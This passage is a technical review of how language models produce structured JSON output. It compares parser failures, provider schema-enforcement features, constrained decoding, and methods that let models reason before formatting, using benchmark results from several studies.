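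## Failures seen by the programs that read the output

Several of the accuracy studies counted any right answer that a judge model could find. A working program usually has only a parser, so far fewer of the right answers can be usable. Galeone and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and a short prompt asking for a JSON object with the fields "reasoning" and "answer". GPT-4o got 95.7% of the problems right, but its usable accuracy was 0% because it wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences and the parser rejected every reply. Gemma 2 9B did the same, with 88.4% right and none usable.

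A few lines of code that remove the fences before parsing would recover these answers. The researchers found that 95.7% of them were right by using a backup parser that could extract the answers despite the fences.

### Changing the prompt or changing the parser

Galeone and colleagues recommend AloLab, a prompt optimiser built by their employer, Alomana. AloLab first runs the simple prompt on 150 practice problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the replies, looks for recurring failures and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version with the highest usable accuracy on 100 other problems. For Gemma, the first rewrite included an instruction to output only a raw JSON object with no Markdown, which raised usable accuracy on those 100 problems from 0% to about 80%.

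The results on the GSM8K test problems, averaged over five runs of the optimiser, were:

| Model | Usable accuracy, simple prompt | Usable accuracy, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |

For GPT-4o and Gemma, removing the fences would have worked at least as well as optimisation, giving about 95.7% and 88.4%. On MATH, a set of harder problems, optimisation raised usable accuracy from 0% to 40.2% for Gemma and 34.3% for Qwen. With the simple prompt, the backup parser had found correct answers to 32.0% of the problems for Gemma and 47.5% for Qwen, so a lenient parser would have done better than the optimiser for Qwen but worse for Gemma.

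The optimiser also depends on a capable model to rewrite the prompts. When Claude 3 Haiku rewrote them for Llama, average usable accuracy on GSM8K fell to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. Each run on GSM8K takes about 1,000 calls to the target model, although using the finished prompt requires no extra calls. The baseline prompt was deliberately simple. A developer who read one of Gemma's replies would have seen the code fence and could have forbidden it in the prompt, but the study did not test this.

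Constrained decoding had a usable accuracy of only 15.3% to 52.5% in this study, and replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as with no formatting prompt. However, the mask enforced only JSON syntax and the prompts omitted the format instructions, so a model could write valid JSON without an "answer" field. The delay isn't inherent to masking either. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that XGrammar, a widely used masking system, slowed four of five models by less than 4% and did not slow the fifth.

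### Other reasons for rejection

Text before the record, such as the prose solutions that Nguyen and colleagues observed, causes the same problem as a fence. A program can skip to the first brace, but this fails if the prose contains braces, as mathematics and code often do.

Backslashes are harder to repair. JSON uses a backslash to mark special characters, so the model has to write two backslashes to represent one, and LaTeX commands all start with a backslash. When Galeone and colleagues' simple prompt for MATH suggested LaTeX, only 47.4% of Llama's replies were valid records. The command `\sqrt` makes a record invalid because JSON has no code `\s`. The researchers say the parser also rejects `\times`, but `\t` is the JSON code for a tab, so a standard parser would accept the record and return a tab followed by "imes". This is worse than an error because nothing alerts the program to the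 wrong text.

Models can also add too many backslashes. In two of the five optimiser runs for Qwen on MATH, the model doubled the backslashes in its LaTeX, and the scoring program did not recognise the answers. The optimiser avoided this problem for Llama by banning LaTeX from the answer field in favour of notation such as "3/4" and "sqrt(5)". In one run, this raised the share of valid records to 77.9%.

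A model can break program code inside a JSON string while leaving the JSON valid. The Python line `print("total:\n")` has to appear in the record as `"print(\"total:\\n\")"`. If the model writes one backslash instead of two before the `n`, the record still parses, but the parser puts a real line break inside the Python string and the code no longer runs.

Other records parse but don't match the schema. Two of the small models that Chavan tested wrote prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes similar errors in function calls, based on 150 requests and models that are now old. One model wrote the text "True" where the function required a true-or-false value. Another called a film search with the invented argument names "releasestart" and "releaseend" instead of "startyear" and "endyear".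 GPT-4 always followed the call format, but about 7% of its calls had an argument of the wrong type and 6% had an invented argument name.

Small models can fail these checks often. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had four open models turn plain-English questions about program code into JSON records, which ordinary software then converted into database queries. The program allowed three attempts per trial and gave the model the error message after each failure. The two models with at least 70 billion parameters produced a valid record in every trial, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 65.0% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 53.3%.

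A JSON reply cut off at the length limit usually lacks its closing brackets, so a parser rejects it. This error exposes the truncation, whereas a YAML record or plain list cut off at the end of a line may still parse with its last entries missing. In JSON mode, a model can also write whitespace until it reaches the limit without producing a record, and the parser rejects that reply too. To prevent this, OpenAI now returns an error if a JSON-mode request doesn't contain the word "JSON".

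### What the providers guarantee

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer schema enforcement. Anthropic moved its version from public beta to general availability in February 2026. The providers support different parts of JSON Schema, so a schema that works with one may fail with another. The table is based on OpenAI's documentation from August 2026 and Anthropic's and Google's developer guides from October.

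| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | no, but a field may allow null | yes, up to 24 per request | yes |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Length of lists | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | minimum and maximum |
| Extra fields not in the schema | no | no | yes, if the schema allows them |
| Limits on size | 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting | 16 fields with alternative types, and 180 seconds to prepare the schema | may reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

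OpenAI and Anthropic return an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature, so the developer learns of the problem before the model writes anything. OpenAI supports fewer schema restrictions for fine-tuned models and does not enforce number ranges, text patterns or list lengths for them.

A program can easily process a refusal as if it were a data record. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field of the response. Anthropic marks them with the stop reason "refusal", but the request still counts as successful and the developer pays for the tokens. Programs therefore need to check the stop reason before they parse the reply. The stop reason also shows whether the reply reached the token limit or, with OpenAI, whether the content filter interrupted it.

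Anthropic's guide also warns that a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends requesting a short explanation instead. Many of the schemas in the accuracy experiments had a reasoning field, so developers can't assume those schemas will work on current Claude models.

Field order, which decides whether a model reasons before it answers, also varies between providers. OpenAI follows the order in the schema. Anthropic puts required fields first, so an optional "reasoning" field would come after a required "answer" field even if the schema listed "reasoning" first. Making every field required preserves the schema's order.

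Google's Gemini interface used to sort fields alphabetically, according to documentation quoted in a question on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, confirmed this with 100 randomly generated schemas; the fields came back in alphabetical order every time. Given fields named "reasoning" and "answer", Gemini would therefore have had to write the answer first, whatever order the developer chose. Google has since announced, in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, that the output follows the schema's order more closely.

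### Coverage of real schemas

In JSONSchemaBench, which uses mostly real schemas, Geng and colleagues counted a schema as covered if the system accepted it and the resulting output was valid. The table gives the share of schemas covered in four of the benchmark's collections:

| System | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
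| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% accepted | under 1% accepted |

The first five rows use a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, while the OpenAI and Google rows use those companies' own models, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The figures also date from early 2025, and Google has expanded its schema support since then. Nearly every system handled the function-call schemas, which are fairly simple, but none covered half of the hard ones.

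A tool with low coverage may reject a developer's schemas up front, or accept them and then fail to produce valid output. OpenAI accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for all of those. XGrammar accepted 69% and produced valid output for 28%, so most of its failures appeared only after the model had written a reply. Outlines often exceeded the researchers' 40-second time limit, particularly on schemas with lists or fixed sets of values.

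Geng and colleagues also ran the four open systems on an official suite of small test cases covering 45 categories of JSON Schema features. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. Masks can also be too strict, and each system blocked valid records in between 5 and 18 categories. The parser can catch an invalid record, but it cannot detect when an overly strict mask has ruled out the right answer.

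### Errors that a parser cannot see

A valid record can still be wrong, as OpenAI and Google warn in their guides. *JSONSchemaBench* gives a hypothetical example in which a model tries to write "89,000" in a number field. The mask blocks the comma, and the model writes a zero in its place, giving 890000, which the parser accepts.

Chavan's September 2026 study distinguishes valid records from correct ones. It tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or choosing function calls. Without masking, the share of records that matched the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models. With either of two masking systems, all records matched. The schemas were written for the study, and the results from GitHub suggest that masking would not reach 100% on every real schema.

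Content scores also rose, but not always to 1:

| Model | Content score, no mask | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The mask fully corrected the receipt prices. The two models that had written them as text already had the amounts right, so they wrote the correct numbers once the mask blocked the quotation marks and dollar signs.

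The mask could not correct a missing step. One task required a web search followed by an email, but Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without the mask. The schema allowed a list with a single call, so the output was valid. Requiring two calls would have forced the model to add a second, but not necessarily a useful one. Llama-3.2-1B did call the email function on this task, but its message body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required arguments were present.

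Chavan concludes that masking leaves a gap in meaning that depends on model size, but the evidence is thin. Qwen3-0.6B's entire average shortfall of 0.057 over 14 tasks comes from one result, a score of 0.2 on the search-and-email task. The study clearly shows that a valid record can omit part of the job, but it can't show how often this happens.

Two fields of the same record can also be inconsistent. Galeone and colleagues found replies in which the reasoning reached the right answer but the answer field held a different value. A judge model put only 1.5% to 1.8% of the failures that remained with optimised prompts in this category.

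*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) argues for measuring the accuracy of values as well as schema compliance. It cites ExtractBench, a test with 35 PDFs and 12,867 labelled fields, on which frontier models had a field-level pass rate of only 4.6%.

### JSON, JSON mode and TOON

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) compared three ways of getting a record from 21 models: asking for JSON, asking for JSON with a provider's JSON mode switched on, and asking for the compact notation TOON. The four test records were a table of users, an order, a company hierarchy and an invoice. If a record was wrong, the program returned it to the model with the error message, up to three times.

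In the best-known results, JSON mode lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised that of the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 0% to 75%. Matveev concludes that constraints help weak models but often make strong models' answers worse.

The averages over all the models and test records, calculated from the published results for each record, are much less dramatic:

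| Format | Right at first attempt | Right after repairs | Tokens for the four records |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 71.3% | 77.6% | 8,122 |
| JSON mode | 70.3% | 81.7% | 5,752 |
| TOON | 41.2% | 67.5% | 8,618 |

On average, JSON mode barely changed first-attempt accuracy, and it did better than plain JSON after repairs. Other strong models did not lose accuracy in JSON mode as the larger Hermes model did. Qwen3-235B Instruct scored 100% with and without it, and GPT-oss 120B rose from 97.5% to 100%. The smaller Hermes-4-70B also fell, from 75.0% to 37.5%, so the cause may be specific to the Hermes models or to how the provider ran them.

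Masking alone does not fully explain the fall. The prompts were the same and the temperature was 0, so a correct mask would have left any reply that was already bare, valid JSON essentially unchanged. Hermes may have written something around its JSON in the plain condition, such as a code fence that the test program removed. The mask may instead have blocked valid JSON, or the provider may have changed something else in JSON mode. The study does not distinguish between these possibilities. JSON mode does not enforce a schema, so the results do not cover schema-enforced output.

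The sample is also small. Each model attempted the four records ten times, but at temperature 0 most of the repeats were nearly identical, so a score of 75% usually means a model got three of the four records right.

In TOON, 90.5% of first attempts at the table of users were correct, but all 21 models failed every first attempt at the invoice and the company hierarchy. Most models handled the same invoice well in JSON. The uniform failure in TOON suggests that its prompt, which used one general example for all four records, left out a rule the models needed.

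### The cost of retries

Each retry adds another call with a longer prompt, because the prompt includes the failed reply and the error. On Matveev's invoice, TOON used 3,626 tokens, compared with 1,723 for plain JSON, although TOON is designed to save tokens. Before JSON mode was turned on, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used 37,705 tokens on the four records and got none of them right. With JSON mode, it used 4,440.

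Hermes-4-405B went from 35.0% to 100% after repairs, but a program in normal use could not rely on this. Matveev's test program compared each record with the correct one and asked for a repair whenever they differed. A real program doesn't have the correct record, so it can retry after a parsing or schema error but will accept a valid record with the wrong price.

### Strict and lenient parsers

A strict format causes more rejections, but it can also prevent wrong results from passing unnoticed. Narasimhan's experiment shows this with the two small models. In one condition they wrote database queries directly, in a specialised language, and in the other they filled in a JSON record that software converted into a query. Subtracting the right results from the queries that ran gives the share of wrong results that a user would have received without any error message:

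| Model and method | Query ran | Right result | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct query | 100% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JSON record | 53.3% | 35.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, direct query | 100% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, JSON record | 65.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% |

The JSON method produced only slightly more correct results but far fewer wrong ones, and it had more records rejected. Whether it is the better choice depends on what the program does with the output. A rejected record means a retry or a few minutes of someone's time, while a wrong one may go into a database and stay there.

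Some of a lenient parser's repairs carry almost no risk. Removing a code fence does not change the record inside it, and converting the string "4.98" to a number rarely causes trouble. Adding missing brackets to a reply that reached the length limit is more dangerous, because it turns an obvious failure into a record that looks complete. Guessing which backslashes the model meant to double can also corrupt text unnoticed. A sensible parser is therefore lenient about the text around the record and strict about its contents, and it logs every repair so that developers notice if a new model version needs more of them.

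### Effects on benchmark scores

Researchers use parsers too, so these failures can distort their results. In Galeone and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to get only 4.1% of the MATH problems right when it had no formatting instructions. With an optimised JSON prompt, 40.0% of its replies were both correct and parseable. The backup parser had probably missed most of the right answers in the free-form replies, since a new prompt is unlikely to have made the model ten times better at mathematics.

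Narasimhan also tested the models as agents that call functions in several steps. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wrote its calls in a tag-based notation instead of JSON, and the hosting company's parser rejected them. These rejections and limits on the number of requests caused 36 of 60 trials to fail, so Narasimhan left the model out of that part of the results.

Exact text comparison can also mark correct output as wrong. The queries that Qwen 2.5 72B wrote directly matched the reference query word for word in 26.7% of trials but returned the right result in 43.3%. In Chavan's study, exact comparison produced ten false failures, for example by treating "TechCorp Inc." and "TechCorp Inc" as different companies. After Chavan removed differences in punctuation, capitals and spacing, 13 real failures remained, so exact comparison had caused more than 40% of the original failures.

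## Trials of methods that let the model reason before formatting

If solving a problem and formatting the answer interfere with each other, separating the two should restore the lost accuracy. In trials by Lee and colleagues, two-step generation restored it for mathematics. Other researchers have built the separation into the decoder or trained the model to suit the format. But a recovery alone doesn't prove interference, because separation may also give the model more tokens, a second attempt or its first chance to reason. Interpreting a gain therefore requires knowing what the baseline allowed.

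### Masking only the formulas

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, switch the mask on and off within a single reply:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and to put each formal expression between the marks `<<` and `>>`.
2. The model writes freely until it produces `<<`.
3. From there, the decoder allows only tokens that fit the grammar.
4. After `>>`, the model writes freely again.

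The main test was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with variables instead of numbers, so that the answer is a formula. The mask enforced correct syntax and also barred variables that were not in the problem. Averaged over the nine open models, the published accuracies are:

| | No mask | Mask on formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Reasoning first | 31.6% | 36.7% (CRANE) |

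CRANE beat masked direct answers by about 8 points, but those answers contained no reasoning. They averaged 17 to 36 tokens, depending on the model, while CRANE's averaged 131 to 269. The comparison shows that reasoning helps, but it is not evidence that masking did harm, since the mask raised average accuracy both with and without reasoning.

FOLIO, a set of 203 logic puzzles to translate into formal notation, is a better test of interference because its grammar permits comments, so a model could still reason under a full mask. Llama-3.1-8B got 39.4% right under the full mask and 46.3% with CRANE, which also used fewer tokens (450 on average, against 550). Two Qwen models gained 3 and 5 points.

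CRANE doesn't guarantee a parseable answer, because it relies on the prompt alone to get the model to write the delimiters around the answer. On GSM-Symbolic, between 88% and 100% of its formulas were valid, depending on the model.

### What a short answer rules out

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a grammar can limit what a model is able to compute. The theorem applies when the grammar permits only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". It assumes a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length.

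A grammar that allows only a finite set of outputs limits the model to some fixed number of tokens, N, however long the input is. Each token takes a fixed number of successive rounds of parallel computation, so N tokens together also take a fixed number. Some problems are believed to need more rounds as the input grows, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A model under such a grammar cannot solve this problem for inputs of every size unless TC⁰ and NL, two classes of problems that most theorists consider different, are the same.

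A companion result covers grammars that allow reasoning before the answer. For any step-by-step computation that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, there is a transformer that can carry it out by writing one token per step. The result does not show that any trained model works this way.

The limit comes from the short output, so it also applies to a model that answers "yes" or "no" without a mask. The theorem supports the advice against schemas with only a short answer field, but it doesn't cover a schema with a free-text reasoning field, because that schema permits infinitely many outputs. It doesn't even cover GSM-Symbolic, where formulas can be arbitrarily long.

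### Switching on the mask when the model stops

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, January 2026) uses a simpler switch. The model writes freely until it picks a trigger token. The software then discards that token and applies the mask until the record is complete.

If an opening brace triggers the formatting, a brace in the middle of a calculation would cut the reasoning short, a problem the researchers call premature triggering. Their preferred version responds only to the end-of-output token, so the record begins when the model would otherwise have stopped.

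The same team repeated the comparison in October with new prompts. Both studies compared the trigger with a mask over the whole reply, which had a JSON field for reasoning before the answer:

| Model and task | January: reasoning in JSON | January: trigger | October: reasoning in JSON | October: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 48.9% | 77.9% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, school mathematics | 84.2% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
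| Llama3-8B, last letters | 28.0% | 70.3% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, last letters | 39.0% | 58.4% | 43.8% | 56.6% |

The January prompts came from an earlier benchmark and gave no guidance on the JSON record that followed the reasoning. In October, Nguyen and colleagues described each required format in its prompt. Llama's 29-point gap on mathematics shrank to 6 points, which suggests much of the original gap came from the prompt. On the letter task, however, Llama scored even lower inside JSON than it had in January. The trigger scores hardly changed on either task, so free reasoning was less sensitive to the wording.

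The October study also tested two-step generation. With masks that enforced the format and required a non-negative integer, nine models averaged 81.2% on school mathematics when they reasoned inside JSON, 83.5% with two calls and 85.0% with the trigger. Every model scored higher with the trigger than with two calls, even though the second call went to the much larger Qwen3-32B.

### Writing the record with a draft in view

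*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses two-step generation, in which the model first answers freely and a second call, constrained by a mask, writes the record. The second call receives both the question and the free answer, which serves as a draft. It can use a different model, even a smaller one.

The researchers explain the benefit through feasible mass, the probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens before masking, which is Z in the masking formula. At each step, masking shifts the model's distribution by a KL divergence of log(1/Z), which is 0.69 if the permitted tokens have half the probability and 4.6 if they have 1%. A model about to write "The answer is" gives little probability to an opening brace. It gives the brace much more when the finished answer is in its context and only the record is left to write.

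On 500 competition mathematics problems, the draft raised average feasible mass from 0.46 to 0.82 for Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.67 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.79 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy rose as well. The main results, given as usable accuracy, were:

| Model | School mathematics, mask only | With draft | Competition mathematics, mask only | With draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
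| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The mask-only schema already had a list of steps before the answer, so these gains don't come simply from allowing reasoning.

It is less clear that feasible mass causes the gains in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues write that models with larger increases in mass had larger gains in accuracy, but their figures don't show this. Llama-3.2-1B had by far the largest increase in mass and tied for the smallest gain in accuracy (6 points), while Qwen2.5-1.5B gained almost 20 points from a much smaller increase. Across individual drafts, they report a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and correctness, but choosing the draft with the highest feasible mass out of five barely helped. The 3-billion-parameter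 model scored 47.0% this way, compared with 46.8% with a single draft and 50.0% with a majority vote.

Their mathematical argument is also weak for large distortions. It bounds the possible loss of accuracy by √(KL/2), which exceeds 1 once the total divergence passes 2. A single forced token with a feasible mass of 0.01 is enough to make the bound uninformative.

### The disputed role of the mask

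Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the mask, while Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the request and Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the prompt. The evidence that the mask is responsible initially looks strong. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B got 71.4% right with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt described the JSON schema, and 43.6% with the mask on. The other five models showed the same pattern.

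But the second call also lost many correct answers that it only had to copy. In a check of four models, a correct draft led to a correct record only 73% to 84% of the time. Interference with reasoning can't easily explain this, because the reasoning was already finished. LaTeX backslashes may have corrupted the copied answers, or an overly strict scorer may have rejected them. If so, the same problem probably also affected some of the answers produced with the mask alone. On school mathematics, where the answers are plain numbers, the draft's advantage for the 7-billion-parameter model is 10 points, which is more credible.

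### Whether extra tokens or attempts explain the recovery

Little of the gain from drafting comes from giving the model a second attempt. Reddy and colleagues had models write 13 masked answers to each question and took a majority vote. This averaged 73% on school mathematics, compared with 78% for one draft followed by one record. When the draft was wrong, the second call produced the right answer in at most 3.3% of cases.

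Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar control for CRANE. They drew three unmasked answers per problem and counted a success if any was right, which is generous because a real program would have no way to pick the right one. On GSM-Symbolic, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35% this way and 33% with CRANE, but the three answers used 608 tokens, compared with 170 for CRANE. On FOLIO, it scored 29.1% with three answers and 46.3% with CRANE. This control rules out luck as the reason CRANE beats unmasked reasoning, but it doesn't test interference, because the masked baseline had no extra attempts.

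Extra tokens are harder to dismiss. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total token limit on competition mathematics, drafting kept an advantage, but for one model it was much smaller:

| Model | Total token limit | Mask only | Draft and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 900 | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 600 | 14.0% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 900 | 28.6% | 32.2% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 23 points without the shared limit but only 3 with it. The limit also cut each draft to 300 tokens, which may be too short for these problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, drafts of at most 256 tokens added 0.6 points to the mask-only score, and drafts of up to 2,048 tokens added 6.4.

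Replies can differ in length even under equal length limits. In the October study by Nguyen and colleagues, replies to school mathematics problems were 15% to 42% shorter in JSON than with the trigger in the six models measured. If formats harm performance by shortening the reasoning, as the results of Lee and colleagues suggested, the extra length is part of how these methods help rather than a rival explanation. This remains unsettled because none of the studies held the reasoning constant.

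Another control is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the mask lowers accuracy by interfering with reasoning. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 got 63.2% of the competition problems right when it answered in free form. Accuracy was 51.2% when the model reasoned freely and the mask applied only to its answer, and 62.6% when Qwen2.5-1.5B was given the model's free-form answer as a draft. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to unconstrained reasoning, but the reasoning was unconstrained in both cases, so the loss must have arisen while the model was writing the answer. The change of model may explain the recovery.

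A better-controlled experiment would put the same finished chain of reasoning in a JSON field and in plain text, then have the same model complete the answer under the same mask in each case. Any difference between the answers would come from the surrounding format. Comparing reasoning the model wrote in JSON with reasoning it wrote freely would then show how much the format had damaged the reasoning itself.

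### Training the model to suit the grammar

A grammar can also cause errors when no reasoning is involved. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) give an example from translating English into glosses, the capitalised labels for signs in a sign language. The model gave "THE" a probability of 0.82 as the first token. The vocabulary had no gloss for "the", so the grammar forced the model to complete the word as THEREFORE-DESC, a continuation to which it had given almost no probability.

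GrammarRL trains the model to avoid such dead ends, without any correct answers to learn from:

1. For each input, the current model writes three random outputs under the mask. A fourth comes from beam search, which develops several candidates in parallel and keeps the most probable.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores every output, without the mask, on how probable it is given the input.
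3. The copy also scores how well it could reconstruct the input from the output.
4. The software rescales the two scores and averages them into a reward.
5. Training makes an output more likely if its reward beats the average of the other three, and less likely otherwise. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

If the four rewards are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the best output has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

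The researchers tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on glosses, on sorting scientific abstracts into subjects and on extracting names. With greedy decoding, GrammarRL raised scores in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale. The gains ranged from 1.0 point for the smallest model on abstracts to 22.8 for the same model on glosses. Beam search without training gained about 6 points on average and took roughly three times as much computation to generate output. It was still better at extracting names, scoring 85.7 with the 8-billion-parameter model, against 78.7 for GrammarRL.

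Training needed both scores. When the smallest model trained only on the probability of the output, it left empty 23.7% of the name fields that should have had a value, up from 8.6% before training. An empty field is valid and easy to predict, but useless. When the largest model trained only on reconstructing the input, its score for names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

Each training run took about 5 to 18 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and a new grammar requires another run. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their results don't show how much performance varies between runs. The method adds no reasoning step, so its gains aren't evidence about interference with reasoning, but they do show that a poor fit between model and grammar can hurt performance by itself.

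### Choosing between the methods

The accuracy gains come from different models, tasks and baselines, so they don't rank the methods. The practical requirements are easier to compare:

| Method | Calls per answer | Added cost | Access needed | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE | 1 | reasoning tokens | control of the decoder | 88–100% |
| Trigger token | 1 | reasoning tokens, plus fewer than 15 for the record | control of the decoder | 99.6–100% |
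| Draft, then record | 2 | 13–46% more time than a mask alone | any service with schema enforcement | 97–100% |
| GrammarRL | 1 | hours of training for each grammar | model weights and control of the decoder | all, unless the length limit cuts one off |

The drafting times were measured on a system that processed many questions at once, so a single user would probably notice the second call more. The mask was also unusually slow in that test, taking ten times as long as free generation for Qwen2.5-7B, which makes the time added by the draft look small by comparison. Developers who use a closed model can't install a trigger or CRANE, but they can make two calls or turn on a separate thinking section if the provider offers one.

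None of these methods makes an arbitrary value random. Even with long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 mostly produced the numbers that models usually pick. If a draft contains 17, the formatted record will almost certainly contain it too. GrammarRL could make the bias worse because it rewards outputs to which the original model already assigns a high probability, but nobody has tested this.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced preferences for option letters and positions in most of the models that Li and colleagues tested, and a method that protects reasoning should keep that benefit. The trials in this section provide no direct evidence of this because they didn't vary the position of the correct answers. Drafting also reduces the distortion that masking causes within a record, because it makes the permitted tokens probable before the mask is applied. It doesn't guarantee the correct relative probabilities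 of different valid records, which is what SHIM and the other sampling corrections are meant to provide.
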